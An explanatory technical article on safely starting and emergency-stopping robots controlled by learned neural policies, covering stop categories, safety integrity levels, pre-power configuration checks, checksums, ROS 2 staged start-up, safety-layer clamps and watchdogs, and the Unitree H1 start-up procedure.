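# Starting up and emergency-stopping robots with learned control policies

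## Why starting and stopping are harder when behaviour is learned

A learned control policy is a neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into motion commands many times a second. Engineers train the network, either by trial and error in a simulator or by having it copy recorded demonstrations, rather than writing its behaviour by hand. Such networks now control robot arms, wheeled robots, four-legged robots (quadrupeds) and humanoids. When one of these robots is started, the network takes control of its motors. Stopping the robot means taking that control back, perhaps in a fraction of a second and perhaps because the network has gone wrong, and then bringing the robot to rest without anyone getting hurt.

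Factories have long experience of starting and stopping dangerous machines, and most of their practice also applies to robots with learned policies. Two of its assumptions do not. One is that a controller that ran well yesterday will behave sensibly from whatever position it starts in today. A learned policy can move a robot violently from a posture that did not occur in training. The other is that cutting the power makes a machine safe, but some robots that run on learned policies fall over when they lose power.

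### From sensor reading to torque

Engineers used to control walking robots with simplified physical models, treating a leg, for example, as an upside-down pendulum. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026) describes how developers replaced that method with simulation, running many simulated humanoids so that a neural network learns balance, coordination and collision avoidance together. The drawback is that nobody can tell by inspecting the controller what it will do when the robot is in a given posture.

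*Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (Atwi, Roux and colleagues, 2026) describes the full control loop for the H1-2, a full-size humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. The learned policy receives 45 numbers 50 times a second: how fast the trunk is rotating, the direction of gravity relative to the trunk, the walking velocity the operator wants, the position and speed of each of the 12 joints used for walking, and the policy's own 12 previous outputs. It returns 12 new numbers, one for each joint. The software multiplies each number by 0.25 and adds the joint's angle in the normal standing posture to get the joint's target angle.

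A second and much simpler controller then turns the target into torque, the turning force of the motor, by a fixed formula:

torque = kp × (target − angle) − kd × velocity

The policy sets *target*, and the joint's sensor measures *angle*, both in radians. *Velocity* is the joint's measured speed in radians per second, and torque is in newton-metres. The constants kp and kd are called gains. The stiffness gain, kp, sets how hard the motor pulls for each radian between *angle* and *target*, like a spring. The damping gain, kd, sets how hard the motor resists for each radian per second of movement, like the oil in a door closer.

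In *ViSiR-Parkour*, Wang, Pashangpour and colleagues (2026) trained a quadruped to cross obstacles using gains of kp = 118.4 and kd = 7.54. With these gains, a motionless joint 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) from its target gets 11.8 newton-metres of torque. If the joint is moving towards the target at one radian per second, the damping term reduces that torque by 7.5 newton-metres. If the policy sets the target one radian away from a motionless joint, the formula gives 118 newton-metres.

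The torque controller usually runs faster than the policy. In the humanoids of *SENTINEL* (2025) and *RAPID* (2026), new targets arrive 50 times a second, while the torque controller runs at 200 steps a second in the first and 1,000 in the second. The motor therefore gets four or twenty torque commands for each target. The torque formula does not check whether the target makes sense, so a wild target produces torque as promptly as a good one. If the policy freezes, the joint keeps pulling towards the last target until another part of the system intervenes.

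Two modes found on many humanoids' controls are special cases of the formula. Setting kp to zero leaves only the resistance to movement. This is damping mode, in which the robot sinks instead of dropping. Setting both gains to zero gives zero-torque mode, in which the joints swing freely. The humanoid maker AgiBot makes zero torque the default in its developer instructions but describes damping as the safe mode.

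The formula also shows why each policy needs its own deployment configuration, the file that holds the joint order, scales, gains and limits. With a scale of 0.25, an output of 1 shifts the target by 0.25 radians, about 14 degrees. If someone loads a scale of 1 by mistake, the same output from the same network shifts the target by 57 degrees and, from the standing posture, produces a torque command four times as large.

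### States the policy has never met

Atwi and colleagues started from an expert policy trained on 4,096 simulated robots at once for about 300 million control steps, or roughly seventy days of experience at 50 steps a second. But an episode ended whenever a robot's trunk touched something it should not, so the policy gained almost no experience of what happens after a fall.

Training simulations commonly end when the robot falls. Wang and colleagues warn that their quadruped is then in a state outside its training, and the policy produces "unpredictable actions". They therefore let the simulation run until the trunk had been in contact with the ground for 0.1 second (five control steps), and doubled the penalty for pushing joints past their limits during that time. They chose 0.1 second because a longer window made the policy too cautious for difficult terrain, while a shorter one gave it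 too few examples. This training still falls well short of covering a robot that has lain on its side for a minute.

A robot can also drift out of the familiar range by itself. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026), a paper on robots that share space with people, explains how this happens in policies that copy demonstrations. A small error shifts the robot's body, which produces slightly unfamiliar readings. The policy then acts on those readings, and the errors compound.

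Atwi and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained an experimental network, modelled on living nerve cells, to copy the expert. Copying alone kept the simulated robot upright for only 10 to 12 per cent of a ten-second trial. They then let the network control the robot, recorded what the expert would have done in each state it reached, and added those actions to the training data. After fourteen rounds, the best version kept the robot upright throughout every simulated trial. When that version controlled the real H1-2, the robot fell in all five runs, after 3 to 9 seconds.

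The network is unusual and there were only five runs, but a version trained by a standard method also fell within seconds. The researchers blame the single idealised set of physical conditions under which both were trained. The expert, which was trained with varied floor friction and torso weight and with random disturbances, walks stably on the same robot. A perfect score in simulation is therefore weak evidence of how a policy will behave on a real robot, unless the simulation covered the ways the robot is likely to differ.

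Robot arms have a milder form of the problem. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that in a pick-and-place test, moving the robot's initial pose outside the training range sharply cut the success rate of a policy trained only on real demonstrations. Simulated practice reduced the drop, and practice by trial and error reduced it most. The only consequence in this test was a lower success rate, but for every type of robot, the pose in which the operator switches the policy on is one of the policy's inputs.

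### The suspended humanoid of July 2025

On 19 July 2025 Cix Liv, a developer with the robot-fighting company REK, posted a video of a humanoid hanging from a crane. Futurism's *I'm so sorry* reported that the robot flailed its arms and legs until the crane came down. Liv later wrote that this happened because "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". A full-body policy commands the arms, legs and trunk together. Liv added that the robot could still walk.

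That explanation comes only from the handler. Futurism cites no log or engineering report and does not rule out a publicity stunt. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, notes that nobody had independently verified the clip. Reports also disagree about the robot's model and the location. Futurism took the robot for a G1, another Unitree humanoid, while Ngo and most other reports call it an H1. Fox News placed the incident in a Chinese factory, but Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* (2025) links the robot to REK, an American company. Ngo mentions another H1 that had thrashed on a crane in a Chinese factory that May, so Fox News may have confused the two incidents.

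Liv's account is nonetheless easy to believe. None of the 45 inputs in the H1-2's loop measures whether the feet are on the floor. If a robot running a policy with inputs like these swings from a rope, the policy receives the readings of a tilting trunk and commands the leg movements that would correct the tilt if the robot were standing. With no floor to push against, the tilt stays or the swinging legs make it worse, and the next command may well be larger. Dynamic Business' *How a humanoid robot had a meltdown during lab testing session* proposed roughly this kind of feedback loop, but that was the reporter's inference, and Liv's quoted posts don't specify what inputs the policy had.

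Whether hanging from a rope is hazardous for a robot depends on its policy, and nobody can tell by looking at the robot. In *HAFO*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with a simulated rope, modelled as a spring and damper pulling on the robot's body, and varied where it pulled and when it let go. In simulation, their G1 stayed steady while suspended and then moved on the ground without an explicit switch between modes. They also report safe start-up from a rope.

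According to New Atlas, the H1's joint motors reach a peak torque of 360 newton-metres. Half a metre from the joint, that is a push of 720 newtons, about the weight of a 73-kilogram person. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) records more such incidents that August, with humanoids thrashing, hitting barriers and, in at least one case, breaking at the waist during preparations for two events. The entry is an AI-generated summary and gives no cause beyond technical failures, so it does not show how many of these robots, if any, had started in the wrong state.

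### Who triggers a stop, and what happens to the power

Machine-safety practice sorts stops first by what triggers them. A person triggers an emergency stop to avert or reduce harm. A safeguard triggers a protective stop automatically, for instance when a scanner detects someone walking up to the robot. A normal stop simply ends the work. *Unitree H1 Humanoid Robot (w/ AI)*, a page from the reseller Top3DShop, lists a command that seats the H1 within five seconds, which would work as a normal stop.

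The difference between an emergency stop and a safeguard matters to whoever designs the workspace. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* for its arms reserves the emergency stop for emergencies and forbids its use as a safeguard, because it depends on someone pressing a button. A person about to be hit by the arm may be looking away and not press it in time.

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop, and IEC 61800-5-2, a standard for motor drives, defines a matching drive function for each. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* shows the two side by side. Category 0 cuts the drive power at once (safe torque off). Category 1 brakes the machine to a halt and then cuts the power (safe stop 1). Category 2 brakes it to a halt and leaves the power on (safe stop 2). The effect of each stop depends heavily on the robot's body.

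| Stop | Robot arm | Wheeled robot | Humanoid on its feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0, safe torque off | Joints lose their drive at once; gravity pulls the arm down unless brakes hold it | Coasts, and may keep rolling on a slope | Legs give way and the robot falls |
| Category 1, safe stop 1 | Slows under control, then loses power | Brakes, then loses power; a slope calls for a parking brake | Joints halt, then the robot falls unless it has first reached a posture that needs no power |
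| Category 2, safe stop 2 | Holds its pose under power | Stands still under power | Joints hold their angles, but the robot may still topple |

The name "safe torque off" can be misleading. The drive maker ABB's *Typical safety functions* explains that the motor coasts to a stop when the function is used. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* says that the function is meant to prevent an unintended start, not to stop a motor, and that outside forces can keep the load moving. It suits a robot that must not start while someone works on it, but it is a poor choice for a heavy wheeled base rolling towards a person, where braking first is better.

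A single arm can use all three stop categories. On Universal Robots arms, the emergency button triggers a category 1 stop, which cuts power once the joints are at a monitored standstill. An external safeguard triggers a category 2 stop, and a joint that exceeds its internal torque limit triggers a category 0 stop. The category 2 stop also keeps the planned trajectory, so the arm can resume its path. A policy like the H1-2's has no stored path and computes its next target from the sensor readings at restart, when the scene may have changed.

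Universal Robots notes that only categories 0 and 1 are permissible for an emergency stop. Both end with the power off, and a standing humanoid needs power to stay up. Category 2 would not fully solve this even if it were allowed. *Safe motion standard EN 61800-5-2* describes safe stop 2 as using an active control loop to hold the motor precisely at its standstill position. A biped keeps its balance by adjusting its joints and sometimes by taking a step, so one that freezes in mid-stride can fall over. In categories 1 and 2, every type of robot also needs something to command the braking, and if the policy has failed, that command has to come from something other than the policy.

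### How reliable a stop has to be

A stop function can fail too, and engineers grade it by its safety integrity level, or SIL. Lundteigen (2026) describes four levels, with SIL 4 the strictest, in *Functional Safety*, a compendium from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. She explains that a level applies to one particular safety function, never to a whole system. It would therefore be wrong to call a robot "SIL 2", even if its emergency stop is.

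The measure depends on how often the function has to act. If that is less than once a year on average, the measure is the probability that the function fails dangerously when called on, which for SIL 2 must be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. If the function has to act once a year or more, or works continuously, the measure is the rate of dangerous failures, which for SIL 2 must be between one in ten million hours and one in a million hours. Each higher SIL is ten times stricter. A scanner that halts a mobile robot several times a day falls under the hourly measure.

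At the weak end of SIL 2, a safety function fails dangerously about once every million hours, or 114 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 1,000 robots working round the clock runs for 8.76 million hours a year, so its owner should expect about nine dangerous failures of the function annually. Most would hurt nobody, because a failed stop circuit does harm only if someone needs it before the fault is found, which is a good reason to test it often.

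Universal Robots reports a rate below 1.8 dangerous failures in ten million hours for each of its safety functions, which would satisfy the SIL 2 figure. The company states its grade on a different scale, as "PLd Category 3", where the category describes the design of the circuit and is unrelated to stop categories. The rates add up when a buyer connects other equipment. If the robot's safety function contributes 1.8 failures in ten million hours, a scanner 3 and a relay unit 6, the total is 10.8, which is outside the SIL 2 range even though each part is good enough alone.

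Testing alone is unlikely to establish such a figure for a policy. If failures were random, it would take about three million failure-free hours to show with 95 per cent confidence that they occur less than once per million hours. One robot would need about 340 years, and retraining the policy would arguably mean starting the test again. A policy's failures also aren't random in the way a worn relay's are, because the same unfamiliar state tends to produce the same bad command every time. Lundteigen points out that the numerical measures leave out some kinds of failure, and that a SIL therefore also includes requirements for hardware, software and working procedures. These are reasons to put the stop in a safety layer of conventional code or hardware between the policy and the motors, because engineers can analyse that layer's behaviour in advance.

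### The order of the work

Before the motors have power, operators have to check that the policy, its configuration and the stop circuit match and work. They then turn on the power, and a conventional controller moves the robot into a known posture. AgiBot recommends such a step in its instructions, using position control before the learned policy takes over. The policy should take over only when the robot is in a state like those in its training, with its feet on the floor if the policy learned to walk there. Operators can then gradually widen the operation, from slow movement in an empty area towards work among people. The means of stopping must be ready before the first movement, because a stop may become necessary at any moment from power-on. After an emergency stop, operators have to repeat the checks before restarting, because the robot may be lying, leaning or hanging in a posture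 that its policy was never trained on.

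## Checks before the motors are powered

A robot's computer and sensors can run while its motors have no power. Most of the mistakes that make a policy move a robot violently are wrong files or numbers that already exist before the motors are powered, so people can find them without standing near a moving machine. Cancelling the startup at this stage is also safe for every type of robot. A humanoid, for example, is still sitting on the floor, whereas it may well fall if someone has to stop it after it gets up.

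People still skip these checks. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, names time pressure as a reason workers leave out start-up steps. It also cites studies in Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during assembly, installation and testing. The manual covers industrial robots, but a robot with a learned policy goes through the same phases and has more files that can be mismatched.

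The table lists the checks roughly by how long their results stay valid, longest first. A file that matched an hour ago still matches if nobody has changed it, but a person can walk up to the robot seconds after the area is checked.

| Check | The start may go ahead if |
|---|---|
| 1. Policy file | Its hash or signature matches the approved one |
| 2. Input width and order | The robot's software supplies the same readings, in the same order, as the training simulation |
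| 3. Joint order and sign | Moving a joint by hand changes the right number in the right direction |
| 4. Scales | They equal the values used in training |
| 5. Gains | The motor drivers hold the values used in training |
| 6. Joint limits | The safety layer has loaded them and their checksum matches the approved one |
| 7. Sensor health | Every reading is recent, finite and plausible for a robot at rest |
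| 8. Battery | The charge covers the planned run and a controlled stop at the end of it |
| 9. Clear space | Nobody is within reach of the robot or where it could fall |
| 10. Stop | Someone has just pressed the button and confirmed that it blocks motor power |

### The policy and the numbers that belong to it

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents, and it changes if even one byte of the file changes. A digital signature also proves who approved the file. Makers of connected devices routinely make these checks on their own software. The chip maker Espressif warns in its *Production checklist* that a device without signature checking installs whatever image an update job points to. A robot that loads any policy file it finds in a folder has the same weakness.

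Approval should cover more than the network file. UniLab, a software framework for training robot policies in simulation, defines a deployable policy in its *Sim-to-Real Overview* as the exported network plus the exact specification of its inputs and outputs. For a humanoid that follows a recorded dance, that means three files: the network, the deployment configuration and the motion. The approval record should include a hash of each, because files from different training runs can be incompatible even if each is valid on its own. UniLab also calls for a policy to pass its tests in two different physics simulators, where both support the task, before it runs on hardware.

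A correct set of files can also end up on the wrong machine. *Serial Number Match* explains that Rockwell Automation's design software for safety controllers compares serial numbers for this reason. If someone deploys an application to a different controller from last time, the software shows a warning that the user has to acknowledge. The company still tells users to compare the serial number with the label on the product.

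The next check is the width of the policy's input, meaning how many numbers it takes. UniLab's *G1 Whole-Body Motion Tracking on Hardware* lists seven groups of readings for a Unitree G1 with 29 joints. With one time step of history, they add up to 154 numbers, and the test program will not run if the network and the configuration have different totals. But five of the groups contain 29 numbers each, including the joint positions and the joint speeds, so the check still passes if a programmer swaps those two.

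The order of a policy's inputs needs its own check. GeneLab, a training framework, exports a list of each policy's inputs with their names, widths and scales. GeneLab's *How to Harden a Policy for Sim2Real* calls wrongly ordered or wrongly scaled inputs the most common silent failure in deployment, and recommends comparing that list with the code that assembles the readings on the robot. Scaling can go wrong even when the list is right, because GeneLab's exported network scales its own inputs and the robot has to supply raw readings. If joint speeds have a scale of 0.05 and the robot's software also applies it, every joint appears to the policy to move at a twentieth of its real speed.

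Joint order and sign are easy to test on a robot light enough to move by hand. With the motors unpowered, one person bends the left knee while another watches the readings. If the right knee's reading changes, the order is wrong. If the left knee's reading falls when it would rise in the training model, the sign is wrong. The reference should be the training model, not the operator's own left and right, because OSHA describes workers misjudging a robot's direction of movement when its position differs from their own point of view. This test checks only the readings. Operators have to wait until the first powered movements, with a gantry holding the robot, to check whether a command for the left knee reaches that knee's motor.

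According to UniLab's *Sim-to-Real Troubleshooting*, when a policy works in simulation but the real robot falls immediately, the cause is almost always swapped joint order, a wrong action scale or a mismatched input layout. This is a developer's rule of thumb with no published counts behind it, but all three errors can be found in the files before the motors are powered. The same page links a high-pitched buzz in the joints to gains set higher than in training.

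The gains to compare are the ones in the motor drivers, because a driver can keep using old values after someone has corrected the file. A displayed setting can also differ from the live one. Universal Robots told customers in its *Safety Notice* (2026) that some network services kept running on software versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0 although the screen showed them as disabled.

The sensor check also catches faults that comparing files would miss. A robot at rest should report no rotation, and the measured direction of gravity should match its posture. UniLab recommends calibrating the motion sensor for 30 seconds before the policy starts, with the robot standing still, because an uncorrected offset can make the robot drift while it stands or walks. It also helps to compare the robot's first recorded readings with those from a simulated run in the same posture.

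Universal Robots describes a test of the stop button in which the operator presses the button on the control pendant and verifies that an emergency stop results. This checks the button, its connection inside the pendant and the link to the controller. Because the motors are unpowered, the test can't show how far the robot travels before it halts, so operators have to measure that later, at low speed.

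### No limits, no power

Joint limits are a special case among these checks, because the safety layer uses them to catch mistakes in everything else. If the limits fail to load, the robot may start normally and nobody will notice until the day a limit should have acted. The safest arrangement is to make loaded limits a condition of motor power:

1. Motor power is off, and only a start-up supervisor, a small program or circuit separate from the policy, can turn it on.
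2. The safety layer reads the limits file and verifies that every joint has a finite lower and upper limit, in the right order.
3. It computes a checksum from the limits now in its memory and compares the result with the approved value, which the team keeps in a separate, protected place.
4. It reports to the supervisor that it is ready, and includes the checksum in the report.
5. The supervisor allows motor power. If the report is missing, late or wrong, the power stays off.

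A missing configuration file has to block the start. Programmers often supply default values so that software will run with an incomplete configuration. That is sensible for a screen's brightness but dangerous for a robot's limits, because a default of "no limit" gives no protection, and neither does one wide enough to suit every robot.

Turning on the power should not make the robot move. OSHA describes an accident in which a worker tripped a power switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm struck the colleague's hand. OSHA lists one possible cause as an installation that violated electrical safety standards, which say a robot must not move when it is switched on. The policy therefore needs a separate command before it takes control.

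### Checksums on arms and wheeled robots

Industrial robots have had part of this arrangement for years. On a Universal Robots arm, the safety system and the operating software, PolyScope, each hold a checksum of the configuration. Universal Robots' *C283 Safety system* lists separate error codes for a mismatch in the robot's configuration, a mismatch in the user's settings and a failure to apply the safety configuration. Hirebotics supplies its own settings for these arms, and its help page *Apply Beacon Safety Settings in PolyScope X* says that if the loaded settings differ from those about to be applied, the arm goes into a fault state until someone unlocks the safety menu, applies the new settings and confirms them.

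The fault does block startup, but a person can clear it in a minute. The page describes the fault as expected and gives the default password. That is reasonable advice for a planned change, but someone who has cleared many expected faults will probably clear the next one without reading it. Clearing the fault confirms an approved change only if the person first compares the new checksum with a written, approved value, which takes a few seconds.

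According to ABB's *Product manual* for its CRB 1100 arm, a safety technician validates the configuration, signs a report and sets the status to "validated". A second person, the responsible safety user, then approves the validation and sets the status to "locked". But if the arm runs in automatic mode with an unlocked configuration, it only produces a warning message. A site that wants to prevent this has to add its own check, for instance by using ABB's programming language to make the robot's program read the checksum and halt if it is wrong.

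Wheeled robots need the same check for their scanners. *Safety configuration file*, from the mobile factory robot maker MiR, lists five checksums for the MiR250: one for the safety controller and two for each of its laser scanners. If only a rear-scanner value has changed, the technician knows to look for the fault in the rear scanner.

The best place to read a checksum is the running safety controller, because a file on disk shows only what somebody meant to load. A contributor to the Universal Robots forum thread *Safety Checksum* reports that the arm sends the value over one of its network interfaces, but only if the controller has applied the safety settings. A start-up script could therefore treat a missing value as a failure. Ready-made products, such as the one described in Universal Robots' *BEHCO Checksum Utility*, also let external hardware monitor the value.

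A checksum can change even when no limit has. In the ABB forum thread *Does rewriting the Safety of Safemove without applying any changes alter the checksum*, one user reports hearing from an ABB representative that the checksum includes the time of saving. If so, saving identical settings again produces a new checksum. This is hearsay, but either way the right response to an unexplained change is to review the settings and approve the new value.

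MiR's checksums have eight hexadecimal digits, which allows about 4.3 billion values, so an accidental change is very unlikely to go unnoticed. But someone who wants to hide a change can often construct a file with the same simple checksum, so the team needs a cryptographic hash or a signature where tampering is a concern. No checksum can show that the approved limits suit the robot's workplace. To check that, OSHA wants a site acceptance test before the first start and periodic checks of stopping performance and safety settings afterwards.

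### Staged start-up in ROS 2

Many research robots and some commercial ones have no safety controller of this kind and run on ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. ROS 2 has a mechanism suited to blocking a start. *Managed nodes* (Biggs and Foote, 2015) describes this mechanism, which gives each node four main states: unconfigured, inactive, active and finalized. A new node is unconfigured. If its configuration step succeeds, it becomes inactive, with its settings loaded but no data being processed, and another step makes it active. If the configuration step reports failure, the node returns to unconfigured.

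To use this for limits, a developer writes the safety layer's configuration step so that it reads and checks the limits file and reports failure if anything is missing. A supervisor then activates the safety layer, the motor hardware and the policy in that order, and goes no further if one fails. Nav2, the ROS 2 software for wheeled-robot navigation, already works on this principle. Its *Background on lifecycle enabled nodes* describes how the system can ensure that all required nodes exist before any of them begins work.

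Biggs and Foote allow a node to configure and activate itself without the supervisor, but discourage this because it interferes with managing the node from outside. They also foresee start-up options that do this automatically when no supervisor is present. Anyone auditing a robot should search its launch files for such options.

Default settings also need checking. ros2_control, the part of ROS 2 that connects controllers to motors, has a setting that enforces joint limits. According to the *Controller Manager* documentation for Jazzy, an older but still supported release, this setting is off by default, so even correct limits in the robot's description file are not enforced unless a developer turns it on. In the documentation for a later development version, it is on by default. However, if the hardware fails to reach its intended initial state, Jazzy shuts the controller manager down by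 default, while the later version keeps it running. An upgrade can therefore add one protection and remove another, so it is safer to set both explicitly.

In both versions, ros2_control activates a hardware component immediately unless the configuration specifies its initial state. To block activation at startup, the configuration has to list every motor component as unconfigured or inactive.

When limits are active, ros2_control prints a start-up message for each joint, which lets operators see which limits are in force before anything moves. In the ros2_control example, the joint has limits on position, velocity and effort, but acceleration, deceleration and jerk are marked "false". A start-up script can read this message and block the start if an expected limit is missing.

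All of this is ordinary software, and deactivating a node does not disconnect a motor. On a robot that can hurt someone, the supervisor's permission should also have to close a physical circuit before the motors get power.

### The safety layer, part by part

Once the policy is running, the safety layer has to inspect every command before it reaches the motors. UniLab's *Hardware Safety Layers* lists seven parts the layer needs. UniLab's code for the G1 includes only a simulated prototype, so a team that uses it has to build the real layer itself.

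The *schema check* verifies that the policy's output has the right number of values, in the right format, and that each one is finite. Faulty arithmetic can produce a special value called NaN ("not a number"), which a simple limiter passes on. The limiter changes a value only if it is above the maximum or below the minimum, and both comparisons are false for NaN. The schema check therefore has to come first.

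The *range clamp* moves any target outside a joint's limits to the nearest limit. It takes those limits from the deployment configuration, which is one more reason to verify that file first.

The *step clamp* compares each command with the previous one and rejects or shortens any jump above a set size. At start-up there is no previous command, so the clamp should compare the first command with the joint's measured angle.

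UniLab applies the *rate limit*, which caps how fast a target may move, after the clamps. This order matters when a joint starts outside its permitted range. Suppose a joint rests at 1.5 radians and its upper limit is 1.2. The range clamp immediately changes the target to 1.2, and with a stiffness gain of 100 newton-metres per radian, this jump would produce 30 newton-metres of torque. A rate limit of one radian per second, applied afterwards, spreads the correction over 0.3 seconds.

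When no new command arrives in time, the *watchdog* either holds the last safe target or puts the robot into a predefined safe state. Holding the target suits most arms but not a humanoid in mid-step. The watchdog also needs to check a time stamp or counter in each message so that it can detect a crashed program that keeps sending its last command.

The *pose monitor* reports a fault when the trunk tilts sideways or forwards beyond a set angle. It matters most for robots that balance and is of little use on an arm bolted to a table. It checks only the robot's posture, unlike the later monitors that evaluate the policy's behaviour.

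The *operator stop* in UniLab's list is a red button that instantly removes motor torque in any state. In UniLab's diagram, the signal bypasses the safety layer and goes to the motor driver, so a fault in that layer cannot block it. This is a category 0 stop, so a standing G1 will collapse unless something is holding it up.

### Three tests with the policy disconnected

UniLab prescribes three tests of the safety layer before anyone connects it to the policy and the motors. A small program replaces the policy and sends chosen commands, while the tester records the safety layer's output.

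In the first test, the program sends a command containing a NaN, which the layer must reject. Repeating the test with the NaN in each joint's position catches a check that covers only the first value in the list, a fault that a single trial could miss.

Next, the program sends a target beyond a joint's limit. The tester has to compare the output with the configured limit, because a clamp using the wrong limit can also reduce the target. If the configured upper limit is 1.2 radians and the target is reduced only to 2.6, the layer is using a limit from somewhere else, perhaps a default or an outdated file.

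Finally, the tester cuts the stream of commands during a run, checks that the layer enters its configured safe state, and records how long this takes. At 50 commands a second, a timeout of 0.1 seconds means the robot acts on an old command for five cycles.

These tests leave out the step clamp, the rate limit, the pose monitor and the operator stop. UniLab does ask for independent tests of the watchdog, the pose monitor and the operator stop in its guide for the G1. Tilting the motion sensor by hand is enough to test the pose monitor, and a sudden jump within the joint's range will test the step clamp and the rate limit. A team should repeat the whole set after any change to the layer or its configuration.

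### One wrong number

An invented example shows how the checks work together. As on the H1-2, the robot's software turns the policy's output for each joint, the action, into a target:

target = action × scale + default angle

If the policy was trained with an action scale of 0.25 and its first action is 0.5, the target is 0.125 radians (7 degrees) from the default angle. With a stiffness gain of 100 newton-metres per radian and the joint at rest at its default angle, the initial torque is 12.5 newton-metres.

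If someone loads a configuration from another project with a scale of 2.0, the same action moves the target by 1.0 radian (57 degrees), and the initial torque is 100 newton-metres. Neither scale is wrong in itself. The H1-2 policy uses 0.25, UniLab's sample file for the G1 uses 2.0, and a sample in NVIDIA's *Deploying Policies in Isaac Sim* uses 0.5. All three would pass a check that tests only whether the scale looks reasonable.

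| Check | Result with a scale of 2.0 in place of 0.25 |
|---|---|
| Hash of the policy file | Passes, because the network is the right one |
| Input width | Passes |
| Hash of the deployment configuration | Fails before the motors have power |
| Simulated run with the same files | Targets move eight times too far, before the motors have power |
| Schema check | Passes, because 0.5 is a valid number |
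| Range clamp | Passes if the joint's limits allow the larger movement |
| Step clamp on the policy's raw output | Passes, because the output is 0.5 at either scale |
| Step clamp on the target angle | Catches the jump if its threshold is below 1.0 radian |
| Rate limit | Slows the movement but lets it continue |

Of these checks, only the configuration hash catches the error early and automatically, provided the team approved the right file. If the approved file already contained the mistake, the simulated run is the next chance to find it. UniLab's *ONNX Runtime* gives a command that drives a simulated robot with the same network, configuration and motion files that the real robot will use.

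Of the parts that act once the robot is running, the step clamp works best, provided it works on angles and rejects any command that jumps too far. If it only shortens the jump, to 0.2 radians for example, the first torque is 20 newton-metres, but at 50 commands a second the target still reaches the full radian after five steps, or a tenth of a second. A jump that large at start-up almost certainly means that two files don't match, so the layer should reject the command and report a fault.

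A wrong gain is harder to catch because the clamps and the rate limit act only on targets. If the stiffness gain is 1,000 when it should be 100, every target is correct but every torque is ten times too large. Comparing the drivers' gains with the training values reveals the error. If no one does this, only a separate torque limit in the motor hardware will contain it.

### Enforced, trained and written limits

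When people say a robot is limited to a certain speed or range, they may mean that a safety layer or safety controller enforces the limit on every command. They may also mean that training penalized the policy for exceeding the limit, or that the limit is written in the instructions to a language model that chooses the robot's tasks.

Universal Robots arms enforce safety limits on every program that sends them commands, including a learned policy. Their safety functions monitor the position and speed of each joint, and the force, momentum and power of the arm. Users can adjust these limits, but the joint torque limit is set at the factory and users can't change it. When an arm exceeds a limit or the safety system detects a fault, the arm stops and loses drive power. A pre-start check can establish nearly everything that matters about the limits: that they are loaded, that they have the approved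 values and, through a test, that they stop the arm. The tester has to allow for the stated tolerances, such as 50 millimetres a second for tool speed and 25 newtons for force.

A limit applied during training affects the robot only through what the network has learned. GeneLab, for example, can end a simulated episode when a joint leaves its range and can penalise excessive joint speed. Neither rule is in the exported file, which contains only the network and the scaling of its inputs. The speed penalty also does nothing unless the developer sets a speed limit for the simulated robot, so a training file can list a penalty that had no effect.

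Before a start, an inspector can confirm that the training file contained the rule, that the rule was active and that the robot is running the network that training produced. Evidence about how the network behaves comes from trials, and GeneLab suggests 100 test episodes before release. If none of them breaks the limit, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3 per cent of episodes, at 95 per cent confidence. This bound applies only to conditions like those in the simulation. Trained limits can't replace the safety layer's limits, but they are still useful because a policy that rarely reaches the safety layer's limits will rarely need correcting.

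Written instructions are even harder to check. If a language model has been told to keep the robot slow near people, a hash can show that the instruction is unchanged, but not that the model will notice a person, interpret "slow" as the author intended, or prioritize this instruction over a conflicting one. Test conversations provide some evidence, but only about the situations that testers thought to try.

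The remedy is to turn every written limit that protects people into an enforced one. On a Universal Robots arm, a signal from an external scanner can switch the safety functions to a stricter set of limits within half a second. This replaces the instruction to move slowly near people with a speed limit that has a checksum and that a tester can check by walking up to the scanner.

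## From power-on to the first free movement

After the checks, the operator can power the motors. Over the next few minutes, first a rope, then stiff joints in a fixed posture, and finally a balance controller keep a humanoid from falling. A good start procedure makes sure that the next one works before the current one ends.

### Starting a Unitree H1 from a frame

The *Unitree H1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, Unitree's German distributor, describes how to start the H1 with the manufacturer's own walking controller. The same order of steps suits a policy a team has trained itself. MYBOTSHOP explains few of the steps, but the state of the motors at each point accounts for most of them.

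| Step | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| 1. Tie a rope to the shoulder latch, hang the robot from the frame and raise it | A collapse while the joints have no torque |
| 2. Turn the arms inward to their limit and lower them; tilt the feet up to their limit | Probably a false zero for the joint angles |
| 3. Switch on both batteries, wait for the sound of the ankles reaching their limit, then wait 30 seconds more | Commands that arrive before the robot has finished initialising |
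| 4. Enter damping mode | Limbs that swing freely when the motors start to push |
| 5. Enter ready mode, in which the robot moves slowly into a set posture within five seconds | A walking controller that starts from arbitrary joint angles |
| 6. Lower the robot until its feet touch the ground and its trunk is stable | A balance controller with no floor to push against |
| 7. Enter motion mode, in which the robot marches on the spot | Removing the rope before the robot has shown that it can balance |
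| 8. Switch to standing, lower the hook and remove the rope | People reaching for the rope while the legs are stepping |

Damping mode is also the H1's emergency command, so step 4 tests that command before the robot can walk. If the joints don't stiffen when someone moves them by hand, the startup should be aborted.

Smaller humanoids start similarly. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree G1 User Manual* allows about a minute for start-up, after which the joints go into zero-torque mode. The operator then selects damping and the ready posture, and lowers the robot. AgiBot's *Startup Guide* for its X2 humanoid reverses two steps, putting the feet on the ground before the joints move into the standing posture. Either order works because a controller can hold fixed joint angles without a floor. Both procedures put the feet down before starting balance control, which does need one.

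The buttons differ more between robots than the startup steps do. Pressing L2 and X together makes a G1 lying in damping mode get up from the floor, but it puts a hanging X2 into its standing posture. An operator who changes robots needs the new robot's button list at hand.

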